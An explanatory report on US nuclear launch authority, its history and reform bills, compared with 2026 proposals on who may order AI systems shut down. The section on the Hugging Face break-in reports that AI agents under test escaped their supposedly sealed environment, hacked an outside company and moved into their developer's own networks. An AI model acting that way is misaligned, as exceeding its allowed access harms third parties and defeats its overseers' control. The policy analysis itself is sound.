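# One Official or Several: The Nuclear Launch Authority Debate and the Power to Halt AI

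## What is sole authority over nuclear weapons, and why is it compared with halting AI?

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The president may ask for advice, but the order doesn't need approval from the military or Congress, and neither can overrule it, according to the Congressional Research Service. Specialists call this power sole authority. People have debated for decades whether someone else should have to agree.

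A similar power came up for debate in 2026. That summer AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves, broke into the systems of outside companies, and legislators began to propose laws that would let the government order AI systems to stop. Such an order could apply to one developer or to every developer in the country. Anyone drafting such a law must decide which official may give the order and whether a second official must agree.

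Both decisions put a great deal at risk, and the official who makes either one would probably have to hurry. A missile from Russia could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service think the president would have less than 10 of those minutes to decide. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the AI agents that attacked the company took many thousands of separate actions over one weekend, though that is still much longer than half an hour. The official may also have poor information in both cases. The United States received false warnings of nuclear attack several times during the Cold War. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a center for AI research at Berkeley, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that people might have to decide on an AI shutdown before they have all the facts. A needless shutdown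 would also do damage. Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio warned in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that businesses that run on a model could see their work disrupted overnight.

Unlike a nuclear launch, a halt to AI can be reversed later, so a mistaken order does a different kind of harm in each case. A rule that suits launch orders may therefore not suit halt orders.

### Sole, joint, majority and parallel authority

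A law can connect officials to a decision in four basic ways. A bank account gives an everyday example of each.

| Type of authority | An order is valid when | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Sole | one named person gives it, with nobody else's agreement | an account in one person's name |
| Joint | all the named officials agree | a couple's account on which the bank wants both signatures |
| Majority | more than half of the named officials agree | a club with three treasurers, any two of whom can sign a cheque |
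| Parallel | any one of several named officials gives it | a couple's account on which either partner can sign |

"Shared authority" covers joint, majority and parallel authority. Joint and majority rules make an order harder to give than it is under sole authority, but a parallel rule makes it easier, because any one of the officials can give the order alone. The term can therefore be slightly misleading, since it includes a rule under which adding officials makes an order more likely.

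Some other nuclear states seem to use shared authority, though they publish much less about their procedures than the United States does. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, a historian's survey of who can order nuclear use, reports that Israel may require both the prime minister and the defense minister to agree, which would be joint authority. In Russia, the president, the defense minister and the chief of the general staff each carry a communications case, and outsiders believe that a strike needs at least two of the three. That would be majority authority unless the president must always be one of them, and Wellerstein could not establish whether he must. In China, the heads of two committees apparently have to order a strike together, but when Wellerstein wrote, one man headed both committees and so had sole authority in practice.

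Officials can also take part in a decision without having any authority over it, and the difference between concurrence and consultation is central to the debate. Concurrence is agreement that the law requires before an order is valid. Consultation is a duty to ask for someone's view, which the decision-maker can then disregard. A surgeon, for example, needs her patient's concurrence before she operates. Hospital rules may also require her to consult a colleague, but she can operate even if the colleague disagrees. US law requires neither concurrence nor consultation when a president wants to launch nuclear weapons.

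### From the first warning to the launch keys

Peter Feaver, a political scientist who once worked at the National Security Council, distinguishes launch orders that begin when the military alerts the president that missiles seem to be on their way from those that begin when the president contacts the military. Planners built the launch procedure around the first case. *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle's 2025 study for the Federation of American Scientists, follows that procedure from the satellites to the launch crews.

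Satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of a large rocket engine almost as soon as a missile launches. Ground stations send the data to the North American air defense command in Colorado, to Strategic Command in Omaha, which runs US nuclear forces, and to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Teams there estimate how confident they are that an attack is under way. Radars in Greenland, Alaska and elsewhere can detect the missiles in mid-flight, roughly ten minutes after launch. Radar and infrared sensing rely on different physical principles, so a single fault is less likely to affect both, but a president under pressure might decide before the radar data arrive.

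Officers on duty meanwhile bring people into an emergency conference, starting with the more junior participants. If the warning pointed to a massive surprise attack, they would probably connect the president at once. In slower cases, the secretary of defense or the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, would join first and ask for the president if necessary. The head of Strategic Command would probably explain the available strikes. Any of these advisers might be unreachable, and the president can decline to hear those who are available. In a 2021 memorandum to Congress, General Mark Milley, then the chairman, placed himself in the "chain of communication" but outside the chain of command, according to the Congressional Research Service.

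If the president wants to consider a nuclear strike, the call becomes a formal decision conference. A military aide stays near the president with a briefcase, the "football", which holds a book of strike options. Staff officers wrote the options in advance, and lawyers checked them against the law of armed conflict. Jimmy Carter complained that the original book was too dense for a fast decision, so planners reduced it to a simpler list, which one of Bill Clinton's aides compared to a diner's breakfast menu. The president can pick from the list or ask Strategic Command to draw up a new option, though there is only time to do this for a handful of weapons, not for hundreds. The president can also decide not to order a strike and wait to see whether the missiles land.

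To authenticate a launch order, the president reads a code from a card called the "biscuit". The code proves to the Pentagon that the speaker is the president. It does not fire the weapons, though people often speak of the president's "nuclear codes" as if they did. In the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021), Amy Woolf wrote that the secretary of defense might help by confirming where the order came from, and that an officer in the command center could do the same. Neither of them judges whether the order is a good one.

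The command center then converts the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, containing the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. Knight-Boyle estimates that this takes one minute. Launch crews open a safe, take out a sealed card and compare its codes with those in the message. On a submarine, four officers reportedly must take part, and the missiles would be ready about 15 minutes after the order. Land-based missiles could launch in as little as two minutes. Nobody can recall or disarm either kind after launch.

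The crews work under the two-person rule, under which no one can carry out the task alone. Wellerstein observes that this rule is standard in every part of nuclear operations except the decision to use the weapons. Each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, for example, has five crews of two officers. Both officers in a crew must turn their keys at the appointed time to cast the crew's one "vote" to launch, and two votes out of five are enough.

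These votes don't check the president's power, because two of the five crews are enough to launch all the squadron's missiles. One crew acting alone could not start a war, but if three crews, or six of the ten officers, refused a genuine order, the other two crews could still carry it out. If the launch centers were out of action, a crew aboard an aircraft could fire the missiles instead. Many people therefore take part in a launch, and each confirms that the order is authentic, but only the president decides whether to launch.

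Officers have a narrow legal basis for resisting a launch order. Members of the military are required to obey only lawful orders, and a strike must meet the law of armed conflict's tests of necessity, proportionality, and distinction between military targets and civilians. A commander who thought a strike unlawful could object. The Congressional Research Service expects such an objection to lead to discussion and a changed order more often than to a refusal. Wellerstein finds little reassurance in this, because lawyers can interpret the law in many ways. After the Senate's 2017 hearing on launch authority, he also concluded that the military had no formal procedure for dealing with a president who insisted on the order.

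General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that the steps are much the same when the president initiates the process, but there is less time pressure because no missile is in the air. The United States has never ruled out first use, which means using nuclear weapons before an enemy does, so such an order would not necessarily be unlawful. Kehler thinks it extremely unlikely that an unstable president would start a nuclear war out of nowhere, and Greg Weaver, a former planner on the Joint Staff, said that a president cannot start one on a whim. Their judgment deserves weight because both men know the system from the inside. But it depends on how people would behave, and nobody in the chain has a formal veto that would make it certain.

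### Why one person holds the decision

The president did not hold sole authority over nuclear weapons in any strict sense when the United States bombed Hiroshima. Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the army's chief of staff, George Marshall, approved the directive of July 25, 1945, which went to General Carl Spaatz, commander of the strategic air forces in the Pacific. Under it, Spaatz was to drop the first bomb when weather allowed after about August 3, and others as they became ready. President Harry Truman knew of the plan and let it proceed. General Leslie Groves, who directed the bomb project, later described Truman's part as "noninterference".

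That changed on August 10, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki. Groves wrote to Marshall that a third bomb would be ready for the first suitable weather after August 17 or 18. Marshall answered by hand: "It is not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President." Knight-Boyle treats this note, which halted atomic bombing unless the president approved it, as the first invocation of the authority that presidents hold today. Japan had offered to surrender early that day, which probably explains the timing. Truman also told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing because he could not face killing another 100,000 people, according to the diary of Henry Wallace, his secretary of commerce.

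Truman spent the next three years keeping the bombs away from the armed forces. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the weapons program from the army to a civilian commission appointed by the president, who could direct it to hand weapons over to the military. In November of that year Truman announced that by law only the president could authorize the use of the bomb. Wellerstein thinks this overstated the law, because the act covers the transfer of weapons from civilian to military custody, not their use. He is also unpersuaded by the constitutional argument, which the Congressional Research Service accepts, that the authority comes with the president's role as commander in chief. The Constitution divides military power between the president and Congress, and it was written before nuclear weapons existed. He thinks lawyers found these justifications after the practice already existed.

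The dispute over custody of atomic weapons became urgent in 1948. The Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in June, and Secretary of Defense James Forrestal, who believed that an atomic war with the Soviets was inevitable, wanted the armed forces to hold the weapons. Truman told him on July 15 that he did not intend to have "some dashing lieutenant colonel" decide when to drop one. He had a practical reason to worry, because bombs then had no locks and anyone who possessed one could set it off. On July 21 he heard arguments from the Atomic Energy Commission and defense officials, and he left the bombs in civilian hands. On September 16 the National Security Council adopted the conclusions of a paper called NSC-30, making it policy that the president would decide whether to use atomic weapons in a war.

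Sole authority was first meant to restrain generals, as *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, Dumbacher's guide for the Council on Foreign Relations, also concludes. Speed played no part. In the late 1940s Strategic Air Command, which would have flown the bombers, expected to need 40 to 45 days to get ready for war, and its commander said in 1948 that a single bomber might take up to five days to get off the ground. The Soviet Union did not test a bomb until August 1949. The political scientist Paul Bracken compared the president, as a restraint on the military, to the safety catch on a gun. Wellerstein judges that the comparison was accurate until at least the 1960s, because presidents several times held back military advisers who were more willing than they were to use the weapons.

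Truman had claimed sole authority over nuclear weapons to prevent their use, but within five years, during the Korean War, his administration was defending it as a freedom to act. In late 1950 Truman said publicly that nuclear use in Korea was under active consideration, and the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to ask for a written promise of consultation. Truman would say only that he hoped to keep Attlee informed. His officials wrote that no commitment to allies should limit the president's freedom to order the use of atomic weapons. Later presidents agreed to consult allies, but with escape clauses. In 1962 the United States and Britain told their NATO allies that they intended to consult them "if time permits".

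Concern about speed in the 1950s at first led to more people having authority to use nuclear weapons. Dwight Eisenhower feared that a Soviet attack would arrive before anyone could reach him, so he turned to pre-delegation, which is permission given in advance for someone else to act under stated conditions if the usual decision-maker cannot. In 1956 he allowed air defense forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking US territory. Instructions he approved in 1959 also let certain commanders respond to a major attack if they had no time or means to contact the president. McGeorge Bundy warned John F. Kennedy in January 1961 that a subordinate commander who faced a substantial Russian military action and could not reach the president might start a thermonuclear war on his own initiative. Until 1968, standing orders also called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union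 and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. Lyndon Johnson changed those orders on the unanimous advice of his advisers. The last formal pre-delegation seems to have ended in 1992.

Better communications and early warning made it possible to return launch authority to the president alone, because a presidential order could now reach the forces in time. Kehler adds that officials also came to think the risks of pre-delegation outweighed its benefits. By then the speed of missiles had become a new argument for sole authority. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to arrive from Russia, and one launched from a submarine near the coast might take half that. If the United States wants to fire back before the incoming warheads destroy its own missiles and command posts, it has to detect and assess the attack, decide, and launch within that time, which seems to leave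 no room for a second decision-maker. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, said the system was "designed for speed and decisiveness". Defenders of sole authority today mostly cite the short time available, although the arrangement is older than the missiles.

Kennedy recognized that little planning had gone into giving the president sole authority over nuclear weapons. In 1962 he told the Danish foreign minister that there was no logical reason why the president should have the decision to use them, and added, "History had given him this power."

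Neither the old reason nor the new one justifies the full extent of the president's sole authority. Fear of eager generals is a reason to give the decision to civilians, but Wellerstein points out that two civilians would satisfy it as well as one. Short flight times are a reason for a single decision-maker only when missiles are already in the air and the president has to respond before they land. Dumbacher notes that the president doesn't have to, because enough US forces would survive a first strike to retaliate afterwards, though the country would suffer catastrophically. Sole authority also covers a president who wants to strike first and has hours or days to decide, and most of the bills that would change launch authority address this case.

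### The break-in at Hugging Face

The power to halt AI became an active political question because of an attack in July 2026. From July 11 to July 13, a large group of AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. On July 20, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, found that its own agents were responsible. It had been testing their hacking skills in an environment its staff believed was sealed, and it made its involvement public on July 21 (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

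The gap between July 16 and July 20 matters for who could have ordered a halt, and of which systems. Hugging Face wrote in its disclosure that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack and that it did not know which model was behind it. Satellites that detect a missile, by contrast, can at least show where it came from. An official with the power to halt only one developer would have known about the attack but not where to send the order. If the official could halt every developer, the order could have stopped the right agents, but it would have stopped everyone else's systems too. During those days, according to OpenAI, the agents were working their way into the company's own internal networks, until a security alert on July 19 led staff to start shutting down the test runs.

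A halt order also has nothing like the chain of command centers and crews that waits for a president's launch order. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines cutting the electricity, the bluntest method, and concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do it fast enough to stop an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. The paper also criticizes current proposals for dwelling on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision.

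Congress first took up the question of who could decide to halt AI. On July 23, two days after OpenAI's admission, two House members proposed a bill to let the federal government order AI shutdowns. One of them, Ted Lieu, cited the hack as a reason for the bill, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Other bills followed in September. In late October, Klaassen and Frazier's *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) still found it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown.

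## Who else would have to agree under the proposals to share nuclear authority?

Nearly all the proposals to share launch authority apply only to first use, and would still let the president respond to an attack alone. *Unchecked and Unbalanced?*, a paper on the politics of US launch authority, sorts recent proposals into those that would require approval from Congress and those that would involve more members of the executive branch in the decision. A milder kind of proposal would only require the president to ask for advice.

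Choosing the extra official is the easiest part of writing such a rule. The drafter must also decide which uses of nuclear weapons it covers, what happens if nobody can reach the official, whether the president can dismiss an official who refuses, and what officers should do with an order that arrives without the required agreement. Most of the proposals specify who must agree but leave much of the rest vague.

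### Why the president would keep the decision to retaliate

The usual reason for treating retaliation differently is lack of time. Jonas and McWhorter (2021) also give this reason in *Nuclear Launch Authority*, one of the most detailed proposals for sharing the decision. Both are lawyers, and David Jonas once worked on nuclear nonproliferation for the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Time is short partly because of how countries choose to deploy the weapons. In *The President and Nuclear Weapons*, former energy secretary Ernest Moniz and former senator Sam Nunn connect the need to decide within minutes with the large forces that the United States and Russia still keep ready for prompt launch.

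Deterrence is another reason. An enemy is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to strike back, and Dumbacher notes that US policy rests on this expectation. If a second official could block retaliation, an enemy might hope for a refusal or a delay. Dumbacher describes an idea that would give the president more time without adding anyone to the decision. The president would decide to retaliate during the attack but order the military to wait until a set hour. She thinks the military is unlikely to adopt it because of how it would affect deterrence and allies who rely on US protection.

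Neither reason makes a president's judgment better during an attack. Jonas and McWhorter (2023), in *Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, concede in a footnote that much of the case for restricting the president also applies to retaliation, but they still think the same restriction would be imprudent when the country is under nuclear attack or about to be.

The line between first use and retaliation is also not always clear. If a nuclear weapon has exploded on US soil, a strike in return is plainly retaliation. A president who fires because satellites report incoming missiles, without waiting for them to land, also believes this is retaliation. Specialists call this launch on warning, and if the warning is false, the United States has started a nuclear war. A bill that treats launch on warning as retaliation leaves the decision to one person, whom a false alarm could mislead, while a bill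 that treats it as first use may prevent any response until the missiles have landed. The two main bills before Congress differ on this point.

### Approval by Congress

The strictest proposal, the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, would require a vote of Congress. Senator Ed Markey introduced it in the Senate as S. 192 on January 22, 2025. Representative Ted Lieu, who would later cosponsor the House bill on AI shutdowns, introduced it in the House as H.R. 669 the next day. Markey had six cosponsors and Lieu had 16, none of them Republicans.

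The act would bar the government from spending federal money on a first-use nuclear strike unless Congress had passed a declaration of war that "expressly authorizes such strike". Congress has not declared war since the Second World War.

The act defines first use as "an attack using nuclear weapons against an enemy that is conducted without" prior confirmation from two officials. The defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs must both have told the president "that there has been a nuclear strike" on the United States, its territories or an ally. A nuclear response to a chemical, biological or conventional attack therefore counts as first use. On a literal reading, so does a response to a nuclear attack that killed the defense secretary or the chairman, because the act names no substitute to confirm the attack. Launch on warning might also count, because missiles still in flight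 may not amount to a strike that has happened, and the act has no exception for them. Government lawyers would probably look for a reading that avoided these results, but the wording offers little support for one.

The 2017 version of Lieu and Markey's act would have directly barred the president from using the armed forces for such a strike, according to the summary in LegiScan's *Legislative Research*. The 2025 version withholds money instead. Because the missiles already exist and their crews are already on salary, the funding ban would work only if officials accepted that carrying out the strike was unlawful spending. The act does not instruct officers to refuse, and it finds that they must carry out a president's nuclear order in accordance with their obligations under military law. An officer who received an unauthorized order would still have to decide whether it was lawful, though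 the act would provide a much stronger argument that it was not.

The president cannot dismiss Congress, which makes it the most independent of the suggested partners. It is also the slowest and the least able to keep a secret. Jonas and McWhorter worry that an enemy who learned of the discussion would attack first. The idea of requiring its consent has nevertheless returned many times since 1972, when Senator J. William Fulbright proposed making the president get explicit authorization from Congress before using nuclear weapons. Other senators doubted at the time that a statute could impose such a limit.

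A small group of legislators could meet faster. Jonas and McWhorter report that in 2016 Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution suggested the president might need approval from a majority of six congressional leaders: the majority and minority leaders of each chamber, the Speaker, and the Senate's president pro tempore. Because only a majority would have to agree, one missing leader could not prevent a decision. O'Hanlon also raised the possibility of requiring approval from at least two Supreme Court justices. Jonas and McWhorter think this unworkable because justices decide cases over months, have no military training, and would have to withdraw from any later lawsuit about the strike if they had taken part.

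### Certification by the defense secretary or the attorney general

Certification is an official's formal statement that an order is authentic or lawful, which the law requires before anyone carries out the order. In 2017, Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman of Columbia University proposed dividing this task between two cabinet members. In Jonas and McWhorter's account, the defense secretary would confirm that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would determine whether it was lawful.

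An official who certifies an order is not supposed to judge whether it is wise. A defense secretary who thinks the strike is a terrible mistake should still confirm that the president ordered it. The attorney general would find it harder to separate wisdom from legality, because people who disagree about whether a strike is wise will often disagree about whether it meets the legal tests of necessity and proportionality. An attorney general could probably find legal grounds to refuse certification in order to prevent a reckless strike, or to grant it in order to please the president.

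Jonas and McWhorter object to the choice of officials. The attorney general has no daily involvement in military affairs, and they think Defense Department lawyers, who regularly assess whether attacks are legal, are better qualified to advise. They also think it unwise to leave out the vice president, who could inherit the launch decision at any moment.

Representative Scott Peters's *Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025* (H.R. 3564), introduced on May 21, 2025, proposes a simpler form of certification. It would withhold money for a first-use strike unless the president decided that the strike was in the country's best interests and the defense secretary certified to five congressional leaders that this decision was "valid and legal". The secretary could not certify the decision more than seven days before the strike. The bill sets no minimum notice, so the certification could reach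 the leaders a minute before launch, and they would have no power to stop the strike even with more notice.

In *Nuclear First Strike Security Act of 2025*, a one-page explanation of the bill, Rep. Scott Peters's office complains that a president can now authorize a strike without concurrence from Congress or senior military leaders. The bill would not change this. Congress would only receive the certificate, and the one additional person who would have to agree is the defense secretary, a civilian member of the president's own cabinet.

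The bill exempts three situations from certification: a war that Congress has declared, a nuclear attack on the United States, and a nuclear attack on an ally. In a declared war, the president could strike first without certification, even if the declaration did not mention nuclear weapons. The bill defines a nuclear attack as one or more nuclear detonations on the country's territory. If the defense secretary died in such an attack, the president could still retaliate under Peters's bill, although the act proposed by Markey and Lieu might forbid it.

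The remaining exemption, for launch on warning, applies when US early warning systems have detected a missile that would land on the territory of the United States or an ally. This protects a quick response but leaves the president to deal with false alarms alone. The exemption also seems to go further than Peters's office intended. The explanation presents the exemptions as a way to preserve the country's defense against nuclear attack, but the definition does not require the missile to carry a nuclear warhead. Because allies include every NATO member, a literal reading would let a president launch nuclear weapons without certification if a conventional missile were detected heading for Turkey.

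### Agreement of the vice president and one other official

Two further proposals would give the vice president a veto over first use. One, which Lisbeth Gronlund and her colleagues published in January 2021, would also give a veto to the Speaker of the House. The president would still issue the order, but the National Military Command Center would carry it out only if the vice president and the Speaker both agreed. Jonas and McWhorter explain that the two officials would assess whether the order was valid and the attack legal, and that their involvement would also guard against a president whose mental fitness had declined.

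The vice president and the Speaker come first and second in the line of succession, and the president can dismiss neither. The government already has reason to keep track of both, since either might have to become president. The Speaker often belongs to the opposing party, in which case a strike the Speaker agreed to would have bipartisan support. Jonas and McWhorter see this as a danger, because party leaders might bargain over a decision on which the country's survival depended. They ask, "Could anyone imagine Trump seeking approval for a nuclear first strike" from Nancy Pelosi? Someone who wants to prevent first strikes might see this obstacle as an advantage of the proposal.

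Jonas and McWhorter would replace the Speaker with the defense secretary. The president, vice president and defense secretary would hold joint authority over first use, so all three would have to agree to it. The president alone would then choose the size and type of strike. Jonas and McWhorter include the vice president because the whole country elects that person and because a possible successor should know the procedure. The defense secretary would bring military knowledge, and would have to take legal advice from the department's lawyers and share it with the other two. If time allowed, the three would also consult the secretary of state, but they would not need that official's approval.

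Their 2023 article ends with a draft statute under which the deputy defense secretary would take the secretary's place if the secretary were not immediately available. If neither post had a Senate-confirmed holder, the secretary of state would do so. Acting officials could not agree to a strike, so a president could not get approval by replacing an unwilling secretary with a compliant temporary one.

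The draft statute names no substitute for the vice president. Jonas and McWhorter suggest in their article that the deputy defense secretary and the secretary of state should decide jointly if the required officials were dead, injured or out of contact, but the draft does not include this provision. The vice presidency was vacant for 14 months after John F. Kennedy's assassination, and under the draft's wording the president could not have lawfully ordered a first strike during that time.

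The article and the draft statute also differ on dismissal. Jonas and McWhorter write that their proposal forbids the president to fire an official for refusing to agree, but the draft omits this ban. Under the draft, a president could dismiss the defense secretary, ask the deputy, dismiss the deputy and turn to the secretary of state. The vice president would be the only one of the three the president could not dismiss for refusing.

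The exceptions in the draft are broad. The president would not need anyone's agreement after a nuclear, chemical or biological attack, after a conventional attack that threatened the country's existence, or if there were "convincing evidence" that an enemy planned to begin a nuclear attack immediately. Jonas and McWhorter added the last exception because hypersonic weapons could arrive within minutes of launch. But it does not specify who must be convinced. If it is the president, then a president who sincerely believed an attack was coming could launch without anyone's agreement, even if the president was wrong or impaired.

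### A duty only to consult

Some reformers would rather improve the advice a president receives than give anyone a veto. In one version that Jonas and McWhorter describe, the president would discuss possible uses of force with members of Congress and with defense and legal experts in peacetime, before any crisis. *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Sam Nunn on Nuclear Use Authority* urged the Biden administration to issue presidential guidance setting out how the president gets "thorough and timely advice" before a nuclear decision.

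If the president only had to consult advisers, the order would be valid whatever they thought. An adviser who could not be reached would not block it, and the president would have no need to dismiss one who disagreed. Jonas and McWhorter consider this too weak, because discussions would probably take place anyway and "consultation" can mean many things. Their objection is right about a president who has already decided to strike, but a duty to consult could still help one who is undecided or has misunderstood the situation. A president who had rehearsed the choices in peacetime would also need less explanation during an emergency.

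Another weakness of guidance is that a later president can withdraw it. Beyond Nuclear International's *Sole control* (2025) describes a December 2024 letter in which Markey and Lieu asked President Joe Biden to use his own authority to require congressional authorization for first strikes. Donald Trump took office the following month and could have revoked such a rule at once.

### What happens when an official is missing, dismissed or ignored

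The table below relies on Jonas and McWhorter's summaries for the proposals of Betts and Waxman, Gronlund and her colleagues, and O'Hanlon. A dash marks a point those summaries do not specify.

| Proposal | Who must agree | Uses covered | If nobody can reach an official | Can the president dismiss the official? | An order without agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act | Congress, in a declaration of war that authorizes the strike | All except a response to a confirmed nuclear strike | No substitute | No | No money for it, but no instruction to officers |
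| Betts and Waxman | Defense secretary and attorney general, by certification | First use | – | Yes | Not carried out |
| Nuclear First-Strike Security Act | Defense secretary, by certification | First use, except in a declared war or on warning of a missile | No substitute | Yes | No money for it, but no instruction to officers |
| Gronlund and colleagues | Vice president and Speaker | First use | – | Neither | Command center does not carry it out |
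| Jonas and McWhorter | Vice president and defense secretary | First use, unless a nuclear attack seems imminent | Substitutes for the secretary, none for the vice president | Only the secretary, and not for refusing, though the draft omits this ban | Unlawful, but no instruction to officers |
| O'Hanlon | Majority of six congressional leaders | First use | The others can still form a majority | No | – |
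| Duty to consult | Nobody | Depends on the version | – | Makes no difference | Valid |

The proposals are weakest on how officers would confirm that the required approval had been given. If the law required the vice president's agreement as well as the president's code, officers would need some way to recognize that agreement, such as a second code. Neither bill provides one, nor does Jonas and McWhorter's draft. A president could therefore send a properly authenticated order without the required approval, and crews in the field might never know it was missing.

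Gronlund and her colleagues come closest to solving the problem because they place the check at the command center, before the message goes out to the crews. James Schlesinger, Richard Nixon's defense secretary, reportedly tried something similar during the 1974 impeachment hearings by telling the Joint Chiefs that any emergency order from Nixon should go through him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger (Wright and Fetter 2018). No statute would have supported officers who followed that instruction. A law requiring concurrence would let officers hold back an order because an approval was missing, without having to argue that the president was unfit or the target unlawful.

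### Councils in other nuclear states

India and Pakistan both assign nuclear decisions to councils. India's government announced in January 2003 that only a Political Council under the prime minister could authorize nuclear use, with advice from an Executive Council under the national security adviser. In Pakistan, the prime minister chairs a National Command Authority of senior ministers and military commanders, but many outside analysts think the army has the most influence there.

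A council's membership list does not show whether the prime minister needs the members' agreement or only has to hear their views. What outsiders know about Russia's three communications cases leaves the same question open. These arrangements show that other governments have accepted involving several people in nuclear decisions, at least on paper, but they are weak evidence that any of those people could stop a leader determined to launch.

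### The bills in late 2026

None of the US proposals has become law. H.R. 669 was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 669 (119th) Bill Overview*, and H.R. 3564 was still there in September, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 3564 (119th) Passage Likelihood*. Both House bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in January 2027, and the 2017 and 2019 versions lapsed the same way. In 2025, Markey's office also drafted the Senate text as an amendment, which he could attach to another bill.

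The bills have few supporters in Congress, and Dumbacher thinks them unlikely to advance in the current political climate. The public is more sympathetic. In polling she cites, 61 percent of Americans were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority, though they would not necessarily support a particular replacement.

The war with Iran made the question more urgent in 2026. Trump began and continued the war without authorization from Congress. Both chambers passed a resolution directing him to withdraw US forces, and in July the House passed another, as the progressive news site Common Dreams reported in *As Trump Ignores War Powers Votes, Groups Urge Congress to Sue*. He kept fighting, and by September campaigners were asking Congress to sue him, according to Common Dreams' *'We Are in a Constitutional Crisis'* (2026). This precedent is discouraging for anyone relying on a bill like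 H.R. 669. A president who disregards Congress's instructions about a war might also disregard its instructions about nuclear weapons, and a nuclear strike would be over before a court could hear the case.

Fears of nuclear use grew during the summer. In August, former Republican representative Marjorie Taylor Greene claimed that administration officials were discussing nuclear weapons in strategy meetings on Iran, as Common Dreams reported in *'Deeply Alarming'*. Nobody has publicly verified her claim. The National Iranian American Council responded with *Reports of Possible U.S. Nuclear Use Against Iran Demand Immediate Answers*, which called on lawmakers to find out whether it was true and to reject nuclear use under any circumstances.

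On October 30, the Friday before the midterm elections, more than 200 civil society groups from around the world urged Congress to prevent Trump from launching a nuclear attack on Iran. The groups belong to Back from the Brink, a coalition against nuclear weapons. Common Dreams' *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran* quotes their appeal. It lists remarks in which Trump had seemed to threaten Iran with destruction, including his statement in June that the United States had "the ultimate alternative". The groups acknowledged that he had said on October 15 that he would not use nuclear weapons against Iran, but argued that his policies changed too often for one statement to be reassuring.

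The groups wrote that no president should have "the unchecked authority to launch nuclear war", but they asked Congress only to assert its power to declare war and to make clear that it did not authorize or condone nuclear use in Iran. Such a statement would put political pressure on Trump, and officers might consider it when judging whether an order was lawful. But unless Congress also passed a law like H.R. 669, the president could still give a valid order alone.

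In April, Back from the Brink (2026) also released a letter in which over 250 state and local officials, worried about nuclear risks during the war, asked members of Congress to cosponsor two broader measures, House Resolution 317 and Senate Resolution 323. These resolutions favor the eventual abolition of nuclear weapons. Dransfield (2025) notes in *We must limit the nuclear option* that they also call for checks on the president's sole authority. Such resolutions express an opinion and do not have the force of law. When the October appeal came out, Congress was not due back until after the midterm elections.

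## Would a second person make nuclear decisions safer?

A rash nuclear first strike would be less likely if a second person had to agree to it. Defenders of sole authority reply that such a rule could make war more likely, because an enemy might doubt that the United States would act. No president has ordered a nuclear strike since 1945, so nobody can compare how sole and shared authority perform in practice. The evidence comes from experiments, war games, false alarms and two occasions when officials feared what a president might order.

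### Speed, secrecy and deterrence

In *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?*, the political scientist Whitlark gives the fullest defense of sole authority. She first argues that one person can act faster and more secretly than the 535 members of Congress. She also rejects Betts and Waxman's smaller change, certification by two cabinet members, because it would still slow a launch.

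Speed is a weak argument against proposals that cover only first use. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, Daniel Post, who once advised Strategic Command on nuclear strikes, sees "little benefit" in sole authority when a decision isn't urgent. He would at least require the president to consult the cabinet, military advisers and the National Security Council before starting a nuclear war.

Whitlark's argument about deterrence is harder to answer. Nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use and must never go off otherwise, which specialists call the "always/never" dilemma. If Congress refused or delayed a launch the president wanted, enemies might conclude that the weapons would not always be available and take advantage. Allies who rely on American protection might conclude the same and build their own nuclear weapons.

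Exempting retaliation solves only part of this problem, because the United States also relies on the threat of first use, for instance to deter a conventional invasion of an ally. An enemy might ignore that threat if it expected Congress to vote no. In *Unchecked and Unbalanced?*, the political scientist Robert Singh argues that deadlock and open disagreement would be a bigger problem here than lost time.

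How much deterrence suffered would depend on who had to agree. Wellerstein doubts that people who propose requiring a vote of Congress believe it would ever approve a first strike, and he calls such bills "No First Use wolves packaged in sheep's clothing". An enemy would probably also expect Congress to refuse, but it would have much less reason to expect a refusal from a defense secretary the president had chosen. Singh supports requiring agreement within the executive branch partly because he thinks deterrence would survive it.

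But the same closeness to the president makes a defense secretary a weaker check. An official who nearly always agrees with the president won't embolden an enemy much, but won't prevent many bad strikes either. The strongest argument for choosing such an official is that even a loyal secretary might refuse a plainly mad order.

Some other nuclear states appear to accept a little uncertainty. Wellerstein cites one published account in which the French president holds half of the codes that unlock the weapons and a senior officer on the president's staff holds the other half. Israel also depends on deterrence, and it may require two ministers to agree. In the United States, some commanders once resisted technical safeguards because they feared the weapons might fail when needed, but the military now operates with those safeguards. Wellerstein suggests authority could revert to the president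 alone under conditions set in advance, so an enemy would gain nothing by killing the second official.

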